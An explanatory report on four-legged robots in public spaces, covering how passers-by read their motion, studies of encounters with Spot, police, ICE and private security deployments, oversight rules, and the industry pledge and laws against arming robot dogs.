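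Makris says "There will never be a 100 percent secure system", so it makes sense for a legal duty to cover what happens after a break-in as well. From 20 January 2027, the European Union's new machinery rules will require that malicious interference with a machine's control system does not lead to a dangerous situation, according to HeadTopics' *ロボットの認識・動作に及ぶサイバーリスク、VicOneが実機を用いた攻撃デモで可視化*. A maker could work towards that by putting the speed limit and the power cut-off in separate hardware that the robot's main computer cannot alter. An operator whose controller had stopped working could then still switch the robot off by hand, if they could reach it.

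## Whether passers-by can tell what the robot will do

A passer-by cannot see a robot dog's route, software or operator, so has to guess its next move from how it looks and walks. Researchers have modelled what makes a movement easy to interpret, and have watched people meet wheeled robots in airports and four-legged robots in corridors and on a campus.

### Expected paths and readable paths

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal expects, and legible if it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it early. This sense of "predictable" is narrower than the everyday one. A passer-by who doesn't know where the robot is going depends mainly on legibility.

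The model assumes that people expect efficient movement. Let $C[\xi]$ be the cost of a path $\xi$, such as its length. For someone who knows the goal $G$, a path becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises:

$$P(\xi \mid G) \propto e^{-C[\xi]}$$

The cheapest path is therefore the most predictable. Someone who has only watched the robot walk from its start $S$ to a point $Q$ has to reason backwards, using Bayes' rule. If $V_G(Q)$ is the cost of the cheapest path from $Q$ to $G$, then approximately

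$$P(G \mid \xi_{S\to Q}) \propto P(G)\,e^{V_G(S)-V_G(Q)}$$

where $P(G)$ is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. A goal gains probability as the robot gets closer to it. The sooner the true goal stands out, the more legible the path.

Suppose a robot dog enters a lobby with two doors in the far wall, six metres ahead. The doors are three metres apart, one on each side of the robot's line of entry, and seem equally likely destinations. Each metre of path carries a penalty of 2 units, an invented figure. The robot is heading for the right-hand door. It can walk directly there, or it can veer right until it is lined up with the door, two metres into the lobby, and then walk straight ahead.

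| | Straight path | Bent path |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 6.2 m | 6.5 m |
| Likelihood if the observer knows the goal, relative to the straight path | 1 | 0.53 |
| Probability of the right-hand door after 2.5 m of walking | 72% | 88% |

On the straight path, the observer would reach 88% confidence only after 3.9 metres. At Spot's default speed of 0.9 metres per second, the bend lets the observer reach that confidence about a second and a half sooner and delays the robot by about a third of a second.

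The formula scores wilder detours even higher. If the robot first walked to a point three metres right of its line of entry, the formula would give the right-hand door a probability of 97%, because it considers only the two doors. A real person might conclude that the robot was heading for the wall. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) therefore limits how far a path may stray from the expected one. In its tests with novices, exaggeration within the limit made motion more legible, but beyond it people became less confident that they knew the robot's intent. The experiments in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) used a simulated dot, a two-armed robot and a human, so the results may not carry over fully to a quadruped in a lobby.

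### Meeting wheeled robots and humanoids

Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026), in *Walking with Robots*, analysed six hours of video of two wheeled cleaning robots at a large European airport. In one clip, a robot stopped in front of a couple and a mother with her child. They could not tell whether it was giving way or stuck. After a few seconds they walked round it, but the robot then set off into the mother's new path, and she had to pull the child along to get past. Brown and colleagues call this the halting problem, a term from earlier work on self-driving cars.

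In another clip, a robot headed for the gap between the first two people in a café queue. They moved apart to let it through, but it stopped and wiggled. Its steering wheel turned fully to the right, then fully to the left, before the robot went round the queue. The robots mostly avoided collisions. The researchers chose clips that illustrated problems, so the video doesn't show how often such confusion occurs.

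The halting problem probably applies to legged robots too, because it doesn't depend on wheels. A robot dog with the one-metre barrier from the earlier example would stop or back away as someone approached. This would keep people at a safe distance, but they still couldn't tell why the robot had stopped or when it would start again.

People also judge robots before seeing them move. In *Robots in the City* (2026), Jang, Lee and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of still images of Seoul streets and asked which street looked safer. Some images included a wheeled delivery robot or a humanoid, and none included a quadruped. Respondents chose the street with the delivery robot over the same street without it in 59% of comparisons, but chose the street with the humanoid in 28%. Both figures were higher at night than by day.

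Fifteen respondents explained what had mattered most to them. One, a woman in her 30s, named both unpredictable movement and unclear purpose, and found the humanoid's purpose especially hard to know. Two others worried about malfunctions. But seven of the fifteen described robots as protection, at least in some settings. The images were still, so the study could record what people feared a robot might do but could not test whether they could tell from its movements what it would do.

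### Meeting robot dogs

The largest study of chance encounters with a quadruped took place at a busy pedestrian crossing on the University of Texas at Austin campus. In *Influencing Incidental Human-Robot Encounters*, Hauser, Kuchimanchi and colleagues (2023) had Spot walk in semicircles on one day and make dog-like movements, such as bowing and wagging its body, on another. After scanning a code, 222 passers-by filled in a questionnaire. On average, they rated the dog-like robot as friendlier (5.86 points compared with 5.17) and more responsive (4.76 compared with 4.15). Most respondents were students, and all chose to take part, so the results probably leave out people who hurried past in alarm.

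*Safe Spot* (Hashimoto, Hagens and colleagues, 2024) describes a laboratory study in Delft in which 21 people each walked past the robot Spot 32 times. Some trials took place in a corridor 1.2 metres wide and others at a crossing. Spot either trotted on straight legs with its arm raised or crept along on bent legs with its arm pulled in. People rated the low posture as slightly safer, at 3.5 out of 5 compared with 3.2, but posture made no measurable difference to how close they came to the robot. In the corridor, they typically walked round Spot, which deviated less from its path than they did.

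A wheelchair user might not have that option. A wheelchair about 0.7 metres wide and a Spot half a metre wide would fill the corridor side by side, so one of them would have to back out. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots*, a 2024 study, brought robot developers and people with mobility disabilities together in workshops but did not test quadrupeds. Hauser and colleagues expect visual disabilities to affect encounters, but they did not test this.

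Being near a robot dog can be stressful even for someone sitting down. In *Human Stress Response and Perceived Safety during Encounters with Quadruped Robots*, Gupta, Shin and colleagues (2024) measured heart activity and skin conductance in 17 people while a Spot and a Unitree Go1 moved around an apartment. Signs of stress rose when robots were present, and were higher when the robots were travelling through than when they were searching the rooms. The researchers suggest that people may have got used to the searching robots because they stayed nearby for longer. These measurements don't show whether people could predict the robots' movements, since a person can feel stressed even when they know where a robot is going.

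Experience with robot dogs seems to affect people in different ways. In Delft, participants who had met Spot in person rated it as slightly less safe than those who had only seen it in the media. But Park, Van de Zande and colleagues (2026), in *Pop-Up Encounters with Spot*, found that people in an American shopping mall felt more comfortable about meeting robots after driving Spot, typically for three or four minutes. Their average comfort rose by 0.19 to 0.46 points on a five-point scale, depending on the setting they imagined. People at the controls decide where the robot goes, so their experience may not help them much when someone else is driving.

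A third of the 753 participants in the mall were children aged 8 to 17. They had volunteered, and staff stood by with an emergency stop. The study excluded children under eight, and it provides little evidence about a child who turns a corner and finds a robot dog there.

Dogs also encounter these robots. *Robot Navigation and Canine Welfare* (2026) describes a pilot study of one dog at home, where she could retreat to her bed. The researchers first estimated the distance at which she began to show signs of stress. They then compared a robot passing in a straight line with one that curved away from her, because dogs often approach each other indirectly to reduce tension. Encounters in public may differ, since the robot in the study moved at 0.3 metres per second, a third of Spot's default speed, and a dog on a short lead has less room to retreat.

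### What legs hide

A car can only roll roughly where its wheels point, so a pedestrian can rule out most directions, but a quadruped can step sideways or backwards without turning first. Ignoring the time it needs to speed up, a robot with top speed $v$ could be anywhere within a distance $vt$ of its starting point after $t$ seconds. In half a second, a Spot at its default speed limit can move 0.45 metres in any direction, and a Go2 can move up to 1.75 metres if it can reach full speed in that direction.

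It is unclear whether robot dogs should move sideways around people. *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026) cites an experiment in which people kept further away from a quadruped that moved sideways or appeared to look at them. But in trials described in *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024), people rated Spot poorly at a crossing and a narrow doorway when its navigation software did not allow side-steps. The researchers suspected that its movement looked unnatural, since a person would have stepped aside. People may welcome a side-step that visibly makes room for someone, but find it worrying if they can't tell why the robot moved.

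Slips are even harder to anticipate, because the robot may take a recovery step before anyone nearby has noticed the slip. One participant in Delft felt less comfortable near Spot after it seemed to stumble, although a count of falls would not have included the incident.

Hashimoto and colleagues cite an experiment in which people kept further from a quadruped robot when it was stationary, because they found it harder to tell what it would do and worried that it would move suddenly. A standing quadruped is ready to walk, so it may look less inactive than a parked delivery cart.

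### Whether it helps to look like a dog

The argument for a dog-like shape is that people already know how to read dogs, so a robot that used dogs' postures could communicate with strangers without training them. The studies in Austin and Delft give this some support, since dog-like movements made Spot seem friendlier and a low posture made it seem safer. One participant in Delft also called the low robot more predictable. Small size may help too. *Non-verbal Interaction and Interface with a Quadruped Robot* (2024) reports that people found the small Unitree Go1 unthreatening and adorable.

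But people can also infer things from the shape that aren't true. In Austin, the robot repeated a fixed routine and responded to nobody, yet people rated it as more responsive when the routine was dog-like. Someone who believes a robot has noticed them may step in front of it, expecting it to give way.

The same posture can also mean different things to different people. One of the 21 people in Delft thought the low robot looked like an animal stalking its prey and felt that "it might pounce". Others found the tall robot intimidating because it seemed to look them in the eye. They took the gripper on the end of its arm for its face. Spot also detects obstacles with cameras in its body, so the direction of the "face" doesn't reliably show what the robot has detected.

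A real dog about to bump into someone usually slows down, swerves or flinches. *Tangles* (2025) describes how members of a design team deliberately drove Spot into one another by remote control. Spot did not change speed or try to dodge as it approached, and it did not react to the impact. People who rely on what they know about dogs would therefore expect a warning that Spot does not give.

The dog-like shape seems to improve how people feel about the robot more than it helps them predict what it will do. None of these quadruped studies directly measured whether people could predict the robot's next move. Researchers could test this by stopping a video after two seconds of walking and asking viewers where the robot will go. Dog-like cues would probably help people predict its behavior if they were tied to the robot's state, for example if it lowered its body only when it had detected a person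 and was about to let them pass.

### Signals of intent

Designers can also add signals that don't depend on the robot's resemblance to a dog. Hashimoto and colleagues cite a study of six expressions for quadrupeds, which used gestures and visual cues to convey meanings such as noticing or greeting someone. The more expressive robot seemed safer to people. The lights Spot turns on in security mode may show people that it has detected them, but the lights don't show where it will go next.

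A visible human companion might be reassuring, because people can look to that person for clues. Hauser, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *What's That Robot Doing Here?*, tested a leash as a sign that someone was in control of a quadruped. The interview and survey results conflicted, and the main study had only 22 participants, so the value of a leash remains uncertain. A leash is also a poor sign of who is in control if the robot is following a recorded route.

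Another approach is for the robot to show when it is unsure. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) describes a street robot that displayed its uncertainty to passers-by. In 15.5 hours of observation, people stepped in to help 29 times. The study does not show that the same display would work on a quadruped, and people might back away from a large robot dog that looked confused.

A low speed limit helps people who miss or misread every other signal. At 0.5 metres per second, the limit in the Delft study, a robot can move at most a quarter of a metre in half a second, whatever its goal. Studies of other mobile robots find that people feel less comfortable and want more room as speed rises. The limit makes errands slower, though, and strangers can't rely on it unless they know about it.

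Most of these signals are visual, so they don't help blind pedestrians. A robot could make a sound when it is approaching or about to turn. In a busy corridor, the sound might annoy other people, and sounds from several robots at once could be hard to tell apart.

To signal what the robot will do next, the software also needs that information in advance. A recorded route includes the turns, so a robot could light up the side it will turn towards several metres ahead. A language-model planner can supply the action it has just chosen, but may not have generated the next one. During teleoperation, only the operator knows the goal. The software can show the latest joystick movement, but someone who opens their door to a police robot would need the officer to tell them, perhaps through a loudspeaker, whether it is coming in.

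## Police, immigration and private security robots

Police forces and security firms sometimes send robot dogs to confront people, while inspection robots usually encounter people by accident. Limits on a police or security robot can come from the person steering it, its purchase contract, or an outside body that checks how the owner uses it. Four American deployments differ in all three respects.

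### Four deployments

New York's police department leased a Spot in 2020 and called it Digidog. Critics found it creepy and dystopian, and the city ended the $94,000 lease in April 2021. Two years later Mayor Eric Adams brought Digidog back, and the department bought two. In TRT World's *Meet RoboDog*, Adams describes how police would deal with armed suspects barricaded in a building: "instead of sending police in there, you send Digidog in there". An officer steers the robot remotely. In April 2026 the department said its robots were unarmed and that it used them in critical incidents to preserve life, according to CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots*.

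Seattle's bomb squad presented its Spot in November 2026. KIRO 7's *Seattle Police unveil new 4-legged robot for arson, bomb investigations* (2026) reported that technicians can operate it from up to a mile away. They can open a door with its arm, inspect a suspected bomb and lift it into a container. The city council approved a federal grant for the robot in April, after a privacy and security review. Seattle police told TechSpot that the robot cannot carry weapons, does not use AI to make independent decisions and does not use facial recognition.

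US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants, published a plan on 27 August 2026 to spend $1 million to $2 million on Spot robots. *ICE wants a fleet of Boston Dynamics robot dogs* (Popa, 2026) reports that ICE intended to buy them without competing bids and listed Fort Benning, an Army base in Georgia, as the place of performance. Scripps News' *New records detail ICE's plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'* reports that by late September ICE had a $1.3 million contract with Radeco, a company in Connecticut, for four robots and accessories, or about $325,000 per robot. The listed uses include investigating tunnels at the south-western border. ICE has not said when or where it will deploy the robots, or what training its agents will get.

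In Atlanta, the security firm Undaunted uses robot dogs to patrol apartment complexes, car parks and building sites. IBTimes UK's *New Robotic Security 'Dog' Patrols Atlanta* describes footage in which a robot approached two people who were apparently breaking into cars. A voice from the robot told them "This area is restricted. Move away! Get back!", and they ran. Bryan Dinner, the firm's founder, says that a person is behind every robot and speaks through it.

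| | New York police | Seattle bomb squad | ICE | Undaunted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated use | Standoffs and other critical incidents | Inspecting and moving suspected bombs | Tunnels and other dangerous or hard-to-reach places | Patrolling private property and warning people off |
| Who steers | Police operator | Bomb technician | ICE operator | Apparently software on routine patrol, with a remote person who can speak |
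| Who approved it | Mayor and police department | City council | ICE | Property managers, it seems |
| Who can review its use | City inspector general | City council | Congress and the courts | The client, and the courts after an incident |

### Evidence that the robots help

Police robots are most clearly useful in sieges, where they can take risks in place of officers. In 2024 a man in Barnstable, Massachusetts, took his mother hostage at knifepoint and fired at officers (Bloomberg, 2025). State police sent in a Spot robot. It checked the main floors and found the man in the basement with a rifle, and he shot it three times before officers moved in (DroneXL, 2026). Nobody can know whether he would have shot an officer on the same stairs, but the risk clearly justified sending a robot first.

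Bomb squads gain less from Spot than it first appears, because they already had robots. Seattle's squad owns five tracked robots, some nearly 20 years old, that already let its technicians work from a distance. Spot is lighter, though, and can climb stairs. Boston Dynamics describes another squad that had to carry a 500-pound tracked robot up a staircase that was too steep for it. The company also claims that Spot can be ready beside a suspicious bag in three minutes, compared with 30 minutes to an hour for older robots, but that figure probably depends on where the robot was parked.

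Seattle already plans to buy a second robot, but whether the improvement justifies the $360,000 price depends on how often the squad uses the first. The Seattle Focal's *Seattle Police's $360K Robot Dog Raises Questions About Spending and Surveillance* (2026) reports that officials will not disclose this. The squad handles about 200 chemical, biological or explosive incidents a year, according to the Seattle Police Foundation's *Arson Bomb Squad Robot*. Over a five-year life, the robot would cost $360 per incident before maintenance if it went to all of them, and $7,200 if it went to ten a year.

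Randomised trials could provide better evidence. South Seattle Emerald's *The Roundup* (2026) interviewed Scott Mourtgos, a criminologist and former police officer whose group ran a randomised trial of police drones in two departments. The trial randomised which calls got a drone in one department and the days on which drones were available in the other. Response times fell in the areas with drones. None of the four robot dog operators appears to have published anything comparable. A bomb squad could choose at random between Spot and an older robot for each suspicious package and compare how long each took, though sieges are too rare and too dangerous for such a trial.

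Undaunted's claims of reduced crime rest on accounts from the founder, one property manager and one tenant. The manager, Carlos Cabello, says people used to gather in the car park after hours to sell drugs and break into cars, and that occupancy has since risen to 99.5%. The tenant reports no longer hearing gunshots. These accounts may be accurate, but they include no crime counts from before and after the robot arrived, or from a similar complex without a robot. A property manager also has an obvious reason to describe the property as safe.

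A 40-year review of fixed cameras found no evidence that they reduce violent crime, though its results supported using them against other crime, according to The Stranger's *Councilmember Kettle Insists Surveillance Tech is Safe* (2026). If security robots have similar effects, they are more likely to reduce car break-ins than shootings. A robot that shouts at people may deter them better than a fixed camera, but it may also only move the crime to another car park.

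### What the critics object to

Seattle's Spot robot carries a 360-degree camera and a microphone. Privacy groups want to know what ICE will record, how long it will keep the recordings and whether it will use facial recognition. Seattle's promise that Spot has no facial recognition helps, but anyone with the recordings could run them through such software later, so the rules have to cover the recordings as well as the robot.

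Intimidation is harder to regulate because police sometimes want it. John Ragosa, the trooper who operated the robot in the Massachusetts siege, told Bloomberg that the suspect was stunned to see it. That reaction probably helped, but a family might be just as stunned when an immigration agent's robot opens their door. Will Owen of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group, told Scripps News of a fear that the robots will increasingly appear at protests.

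Critics also expect owners to find new uses for a robot once they have it. Honolulu's police bought a Spot with pandemic relief money and have not used it since 2021. Honolulu Civil Beat (2025) reported that the department was looking into other uses for the robot, such as "searches and surveillance". Police in Renton, near Seattle, introduced drones in 2015 to map serious collisions, and most divisions of the department now use them. Undaunted is reportedly seeking contracts with police.

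New uses can be good. Renton's drones, for example, now look for missing people. The objection is that a new use can begin without approval. A council that approved a robot to handle bombs has not considered whether it should patrol a housing estate, and without usage records the council may not learn that the patrols have started.

### What the maker can do about misuse

A manufacturer has the most control before it sells a robot. When Boston Dynamics began selling Spot online in 2020, an executive said the company had refused to sell the robot to someone who wanted it for a haunted house (Daily Herald, *Dog-like robots now on sale for $75,000, with conditions*). After delivery, the company relies mainly on its contract.

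The December 2025 version of Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* prohibits using Spot as a weapon or to intentionally harm or intimidate anyone. If a customer breaks this rule, the software licence ends automatically and the company "may disable some or all Product functionality". American police customers must also take a training course and publish a use policy before the first delivery. The policy should address privacy, surveillance, civil rights and weapons.

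Patrick Eddington, who studies homeland security and civil liberties at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that such terms cannot stop misuse while it is happening. In FedScoop's *ICE plans for robodogs met with concern by privacy experts*, he imagines ICE agents using robot dogs to herd migrants they are chasing. The agent with the controller steers the robot over a network the government has chosen, and the maker cannot override the commands. The maker's contract governs the purchase, so during the chase the migrants depend on the agent's restraint. Lawsuits, official oversight and public pressure come afterwards.

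Boston Dynamics has the right to disable a robot, but would struggle to use it in time to stop a chase. Its staff would have to learn of the chase, judge that it broke the terms and reach the robot over a network within minutes. The company's *Spot Privacy Notice* describes customers sending it performance data "from time-to-time", which does not suggest that anyone there is watching live. An agency that isolates its robots to keep hackers out would probably shut out the manufacturer too.

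Leasing gives Boston Dynamics more power than selling because it still owns the robot. Its *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* allow it to inspect a robot on ten days' notice and repossess it after a serious breach. But ten days is far too long for Eddington's example, and ICE is buying its robots, not leasing them. It is buying them through Radeco, and the terms of sale bind the customer named on the order, so it is unclear whether ICE itself has accepted those terms.

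Boston Dynamics says that its terms prohibit weaponization and that customers typically use Spot to keep people out of danger. It denied to Scripps News that the robots will support immigrant detentions or deportations. But the company did not answer questions about what happens when a customer breaks the terms, according to NHPR's *ICE plans to buy robot dogs made in Mass* (2026). ICE says that Spot lets officers assess a dangerous place before anyone enters, that it does not replace officers or their judgement, and that the agency reviews its technology for compliance with law enforcement policy.

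Boston Dynamics may sincerely believe what it told Scripps News, but its denial is a prediction about what a customer will do, and it has no way of making sure the prediction holds. Some of the contract documents support the denial, since they mention tunnels and toxic gas, the sort of hazards the company has in mind. But they also describe a five-foot arm that can see on top of closets and bunk beds, which suggests rooms where people live or sleep. When FedScoop asked ICE about the robots, the agency's spokesperson spoke of giving officers the tools to "safely arrest and remove" people.

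Eddington is right that a contract cannot stop misuse as it happens. Limits built into the machine still apply, though, such as Spot's ordinary speed limit, which holds during a chase no matter who has the controller. The contract also has some effect before and after misuse. Lawyers and journalists can compare what the agents did with a published use policy, and the company can refuse to supply more robots. That threat would worry a police force planning a fleet more than an agency that already has the four robots it wanted.

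Boston Dynamics could build a remote override for its own use, but it would give attackers another way to break in. Police would also have good reason to distrust a robot that the company might switch off during a siege. And the company would have to judge remotely whether a police operation was lawful, with little view of it.

### Whether robots only observe

An opinion article in Observer argues that the boundary "robots observe, humans decide" holds wherever these systems work. This matches what the police departments say about their robots and the use of force, but it describes the robots' other work less well.

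Seattle's robot opens doors and picks up explosives, police in Massachusetts used theirs to corner a man, and Undaunted's robot orders people to leave. A person chose each of these actions, but they go beyond surveillance. People make fewer of the decisions when a robot walks without an operator. ICE says it will operate its robots remotely, but its supplier, Radeco, considers autonomous walking one of the robot's main advantages. On Boston Dynamics' website, Radeco's chief executive, Keith Lovendale, praises Spot for Autowalk, a feature that lets it repeat recorded routes.

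Some situations are easier to judge through a camera than others. The picture from the basement could show officers that the man had a rifle and where he was standing. The article in Observer gives two harder cases. Someone lying on the pavement at 3 a.m. might be drunk, unconscious or the victim of an assault, and someone wrenching at a car door might be a thief or the owner. Undaunted's arrangement has an advantage over a silent camera in such cases because the operator can speak through the robot and ask.

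Operating a robot from a distance can improve an officer's judgement. An officer in a doorway who sees a hand move may have less than a second to respond, while an operator outside can wait, because only the robot is at risk. But Eleni Manis, also of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, warns that officers who make life-or-death decisions through an armed robot "may not appreciate the gravity of what they're doing". Both effects seem plausible. If the robot is unarmed, the benefit of distance probably outweighs the harm, although an operator who misreads the video could still send armed officers to the wrong room.

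Software can also influence an operator's decision by filtering what the operator sees. According to IBTimes UK, Undaunted's robot changes its manner when it detects suspicious behaviour. Suppose 10,000 people open a car door in a car park and ten of them are thieves. If the software flags 90% of the thieves and 1% of everyone else, it raises about 109 alerts, about 100 of them for innocent people. An operator who trusted every alert would order away about eleven innocent people for each thief. These rates are invented, but thieves are rare in any car park, so most alerts could be false even with fairly accurate software.

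The operator also needs time to look. Dinner's statement that there is a person behind every robot leaves open whether each person has one robot or several. If each of $N$ robots needs attention for a share $p$ of the time, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one other robot needs the operator during a given incident is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^{N-1}$$

If each robot needs three minutes of attention an hour, $p$ is 5%. An operator with two robots would face a competing demand in 5% of incidents, rising to 37% with ten robots and 62% with twenty. The true figures could well be higher, because incidents in car parks tend to happen on the same nights. When two robots need attention at once, the operator has to leave one to its software or decide quickly about both. A firm could still say truthfully that a human makes every decision, so a city that wants human judgement should ask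 how many robots each operator handles.

### Approval, policies and usage reports

New York's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 requires the police to publish a draft policy at least 90 days before they use a new surveillance technology. The public has 45 days to comment. The police commissioner then has 45 days to consider the comments and publish a final version, which nobody outside the department has to approve.

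The NYPD published no separate policy for Digidog, arguing that an existing policy on "situational awareness cameras" already covered the robot. The New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024) concluded instead that Digidog had distinct capabilities and should have had its own policy in 2021, and that the enhancements to the 2023 robots needed at least an addendum. The inspector general seems to have the stronger argument, because Digidog, unlike a fixed camera, can climb the stairs to someone's flat.

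Compliance would have caused very little delay. The mayor announced the new Digidogs on 11 April 2023, and they were to enter use that summer. If the department had published a draft policy the same day, it could have started using them on 10 July. City & State New York (2024) reported that the department did publish a separate draft policy for subway gun scanners and opened it to 45 days of comment.

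The inspector general can audit the department and recommend changes, but the department can refuse them. By 2026 the department had fully implemented 159 of 275 recommendations on all subjects and rejected 47, according to the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General* (2026). Those totals do not show whether Digidog now has its own policy. The 2024 finding did not take the robots out of service. Public anger had forced their withdrawal in 2021, without any audit, but they returned under the next mayor.

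Seattle's council voted on the robot before it arrived, which gave the council more power than anyone outside the police had in New York. The city's surveillance ordinance can also produce a lot of information. For a proposal to use up to three fire department drones, Seattle Fire Department's *Seattle Fire proposes new technology for fire, medical and rescue responses* (2026) announced four public meetings and a comment period, and estimated that the department would have used the drones 2,589 times in 2025. The bomb squad has given no such figure for Spot, though a second one is planned.

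Wichita, Kansas, is the clearest case of a council changing a deployment. Police there asked for two robots at $650,000, one for the bomb squad and one for SWAT, the team that handles armed suspects. *Kan. City OKs $340K Robot Dog for Police After Narrow Council Vote* reports that the council voted 4–3 for one robot, assigned to the bomb squad. The council also required the police to supply a deployment policy and data on the robot's use and effectiveness. It chose one robot mainly because of cost, but the choice also affects the public, since a bomb squad robot should come near far fewer people than one used in raids.

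Such a report would be most useful if it listed the purpose of each deployment, whether the robot entered a home and what recordings the police kept. A council could then see whether the police had started using a bomb robot for other purposes. It could also refuse to fund a second robot, which is a stronger sanction than an audit that the police may reject.

City councils have no vote on what ICE buys. If Boston Dynamics' terms bind the agency, it must publish a use policy before the first robot arrives, which would give outsiders at least one document to check the four robots' actions against.

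## The campaign against armed robot dogs

Boston Dynamics forbids its customers to arm Spot. In October 2022, it joined Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree in an open letter asking the whole industry to keep weapons off such robots. I-Connect007's *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022) reproduces the letter. Armies have since shown quadrupeds armed with rifles, grenade launchers and small missiles, and some of these robots came from a company that had signed the letter.

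### What the letter promised

The companies were worried about robots that anyone can buy and that can reach places where people live and work. They wrote that arming these robots "raises new risks of harm and serious ethical issues" (Fortune, 2022). They pledged not to weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software behind them, and said "we will not support others to do so" (quoted in Michigan Tech, 2022). They also said they would try to make sure that customers didn't arm the robots (Liarokapis, *Not Weaponizing Robots*, 2022).

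The pledge applies only to companies that signed it, and nobody is responsible for checking compliance or punishing violations. The phrase "general-purpose" also seems to allow robots designed as weapons from the start. Liarokapis notes that the companies did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves. A signatory can still sell unarmed robots to an army, and EurAsian Times reports that Britain has tested Spot for use alongside ground troops.

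Companies can also change their minds about such promises. EFF, an American digital rights group, cites Skydio, which supplies drones to many US police forces and did not sign the 2022 letter. Its chief executive, Adam Bry, said in 2026 that the company had been wrong to give the impression that it would stop the military from arming its drones.

### Whether Unitree kept to it

In May 2024 China's state broadcaster showed Unitree's B1 quadrupeds in a joint Chinese-Cambodian exercise, according to the research firm Kharon. A Chinese soldier said on camera that the robot could replace people in "reconnaissance and target strikes". Majumdar's *PLA demonstrates robotic dogs for reconnaissance, combat* describes a robot dog with a machine gun at the same exercise. ThreatBeat reports that Unitree robots carried rifles and rocket launchers in a July 2025 exercise at a college in Chongqing.

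Unitree said in August 2025 that it had always been a civilian company and that third parties had made all the military modifications. That may well be true, since Unitree sells too many robots, at too low a price, to track each one. It sold 18,000 quadrupeds in 2025, according to *How U.S. military funding propelled China's robot dogs*, a Reuters investigation published in The Standard, and its cheapest Go2 costs $1,600.

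But the pledge also covers helping others arm robots, and blaming third parties does not explain what Unitree did to stop them. Aktuálně.cz's *Robopsi s puškami vpadnou do domu jako první* reports that Kharon found the company had sold robots to almost thirty Chinese universities, many with links to military research. These sales don't prove that Unitree helped to arm anything, since universities also buy robot dogs for ordinary research. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies, which limits the US military's future use of its technology.

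Outsiders may never be able to tell whether Unitree has kept its promise, which limits the promise's value. Austin Wang, an analyst quoted by Kharon, points out that new Chinese rules restrict what anyone may publish about the military. Unitree might therefore be breaking the law if it disclosed what it knew about the army's use of its robots.

### Makers that did not sign

Ghost Robotics, the American maker of the Vision 60, is the best-known absentee. The American Civil Liberties Union of Florida says the company has built a robot with a rifle and marketed it to the military. In July 2023 the US Army told the defence publication Janes that it was exploring how to mount its new infantry rifle on a Vision 60. EurAsian Times reports that US Marine special operators were testing robot dogs with machine guns in 2024, a few weeks before the exercise in Cambodia.

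Taiwan's military research institute showed three armed robot dogs on 2 June 2026. PLO's *Đài Loan 'trình làng' robot chó cầm súng* reports that they were apparently based on the Vision 60 and that the institute sees uses for such robots in coastal surveillance and guarding bases.

China's state arms maker, China South Industries Group, has gone further with its "robot wolves", designed for combat. The first version, shown in 2024, weighs about 70 kg. In exercises it has carried a rifle and entered buildings ahead of soldiers. Brasil 247's *China apresenta "matilha robótica" armada com micromísseis em exercício militar urbano* describes a newer version from March 2026, already in mass production, that can carry 25 kg, run at 15 km an hour and fire micro-missiles or grenades. The robots normally find and aim at targets automatically, and a human operator authorises the attack. CGTN's *China's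 'robotic wolves' rehearse ahead of Airshow China* (2026) reported that a group of robot wolves rehearsed in late November 2026 for an air show.

Most of this evidence comes from armies and manufacturers promoting their own equipment, so it reveals little about how well the robots would shoot in combat. It does show that the 2022 letter has not kept weapons off four-legged robots.

### San Francisco changes its mind

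In 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman during a mass shooting by attaching explosives to a wheeled bomb-disposal robot. The ACLU of Florida later wrote that this was still the only deadly use of a robot by American police.

In March 2021, while the New York police were leasing Digidog, city council members proposed a bill that would have stopped the police from using an armed robot or threatening anyone with one. The bill was only fifteen lines long, according to Wood's *A New York City Councilmember has proposed the first bill*. Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) recommended it as a model for other cities, but a council member was still calling for a ban in 2026.

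In late 2022, San Francisco's legislators voted to let police use robots for deadly force, then reversed the decision within days. Before the vote, the Electronic Frontier Foundation had argued that police equipment meant for extreme cases tends to spread to everyday ones, citing military-grade Predator drones flown over protests.

EFF credits San Francisco with being the first city to ban deadly force by police robots, but considers the ban too narrow. The ban does not cover pepper spray, rubber bullets or tasers, which can also injure people. A later board could also change the policy again.

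### The Massachusetts bill

The bill in Massachusetts is much broader and would have the force of law. Its sponsors filed an early version in 2023, as the ACLU of Massachusetts announced. The state's House of Representatives passed the current version by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May 2026. Massachusetts House of Representatives' *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026) would make it a crime to knowingly make, modify, sell, possess or operate a robot or drone with a weapon mounted on it. A first offence would carry 18 months to five years in custody. The bill would also ban using any robot, armed or not, to threaten a crime, criminally harass someone or physically restrain them. Individuals could sue over violations.

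"Weapon" includes anything designed to injure or incapacitate a person, such as a chemical irritant. Someone who fixed a can of pepper spray to a Go2 would face the same minimum sentence as someone who fixed a rifle to it, which seems harsh. The Massachusetts Senate's draft, *An Act to ensure the responsible use of advanced robotic technologies* (2025), lists flamethrowers among its examples, but the House version does not. A seller of flamethrower robots might therefore argue that they are designed to burn weeds, not to injure people.

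The armed forces, the state's National Guard and defence contractors working within their contracts are exempt, and the attorney general can grant waivers for purposes such as education and entertainment. Athol Daily News (2026) reported that police could use armed robots for bomb disposal or imminent threats, but under the text, an imminent threat of death or serious injury only allows them to destroy property. Police could use a robot to blow open a door, but not to shoot the person behind it or fill the room with tear gas.

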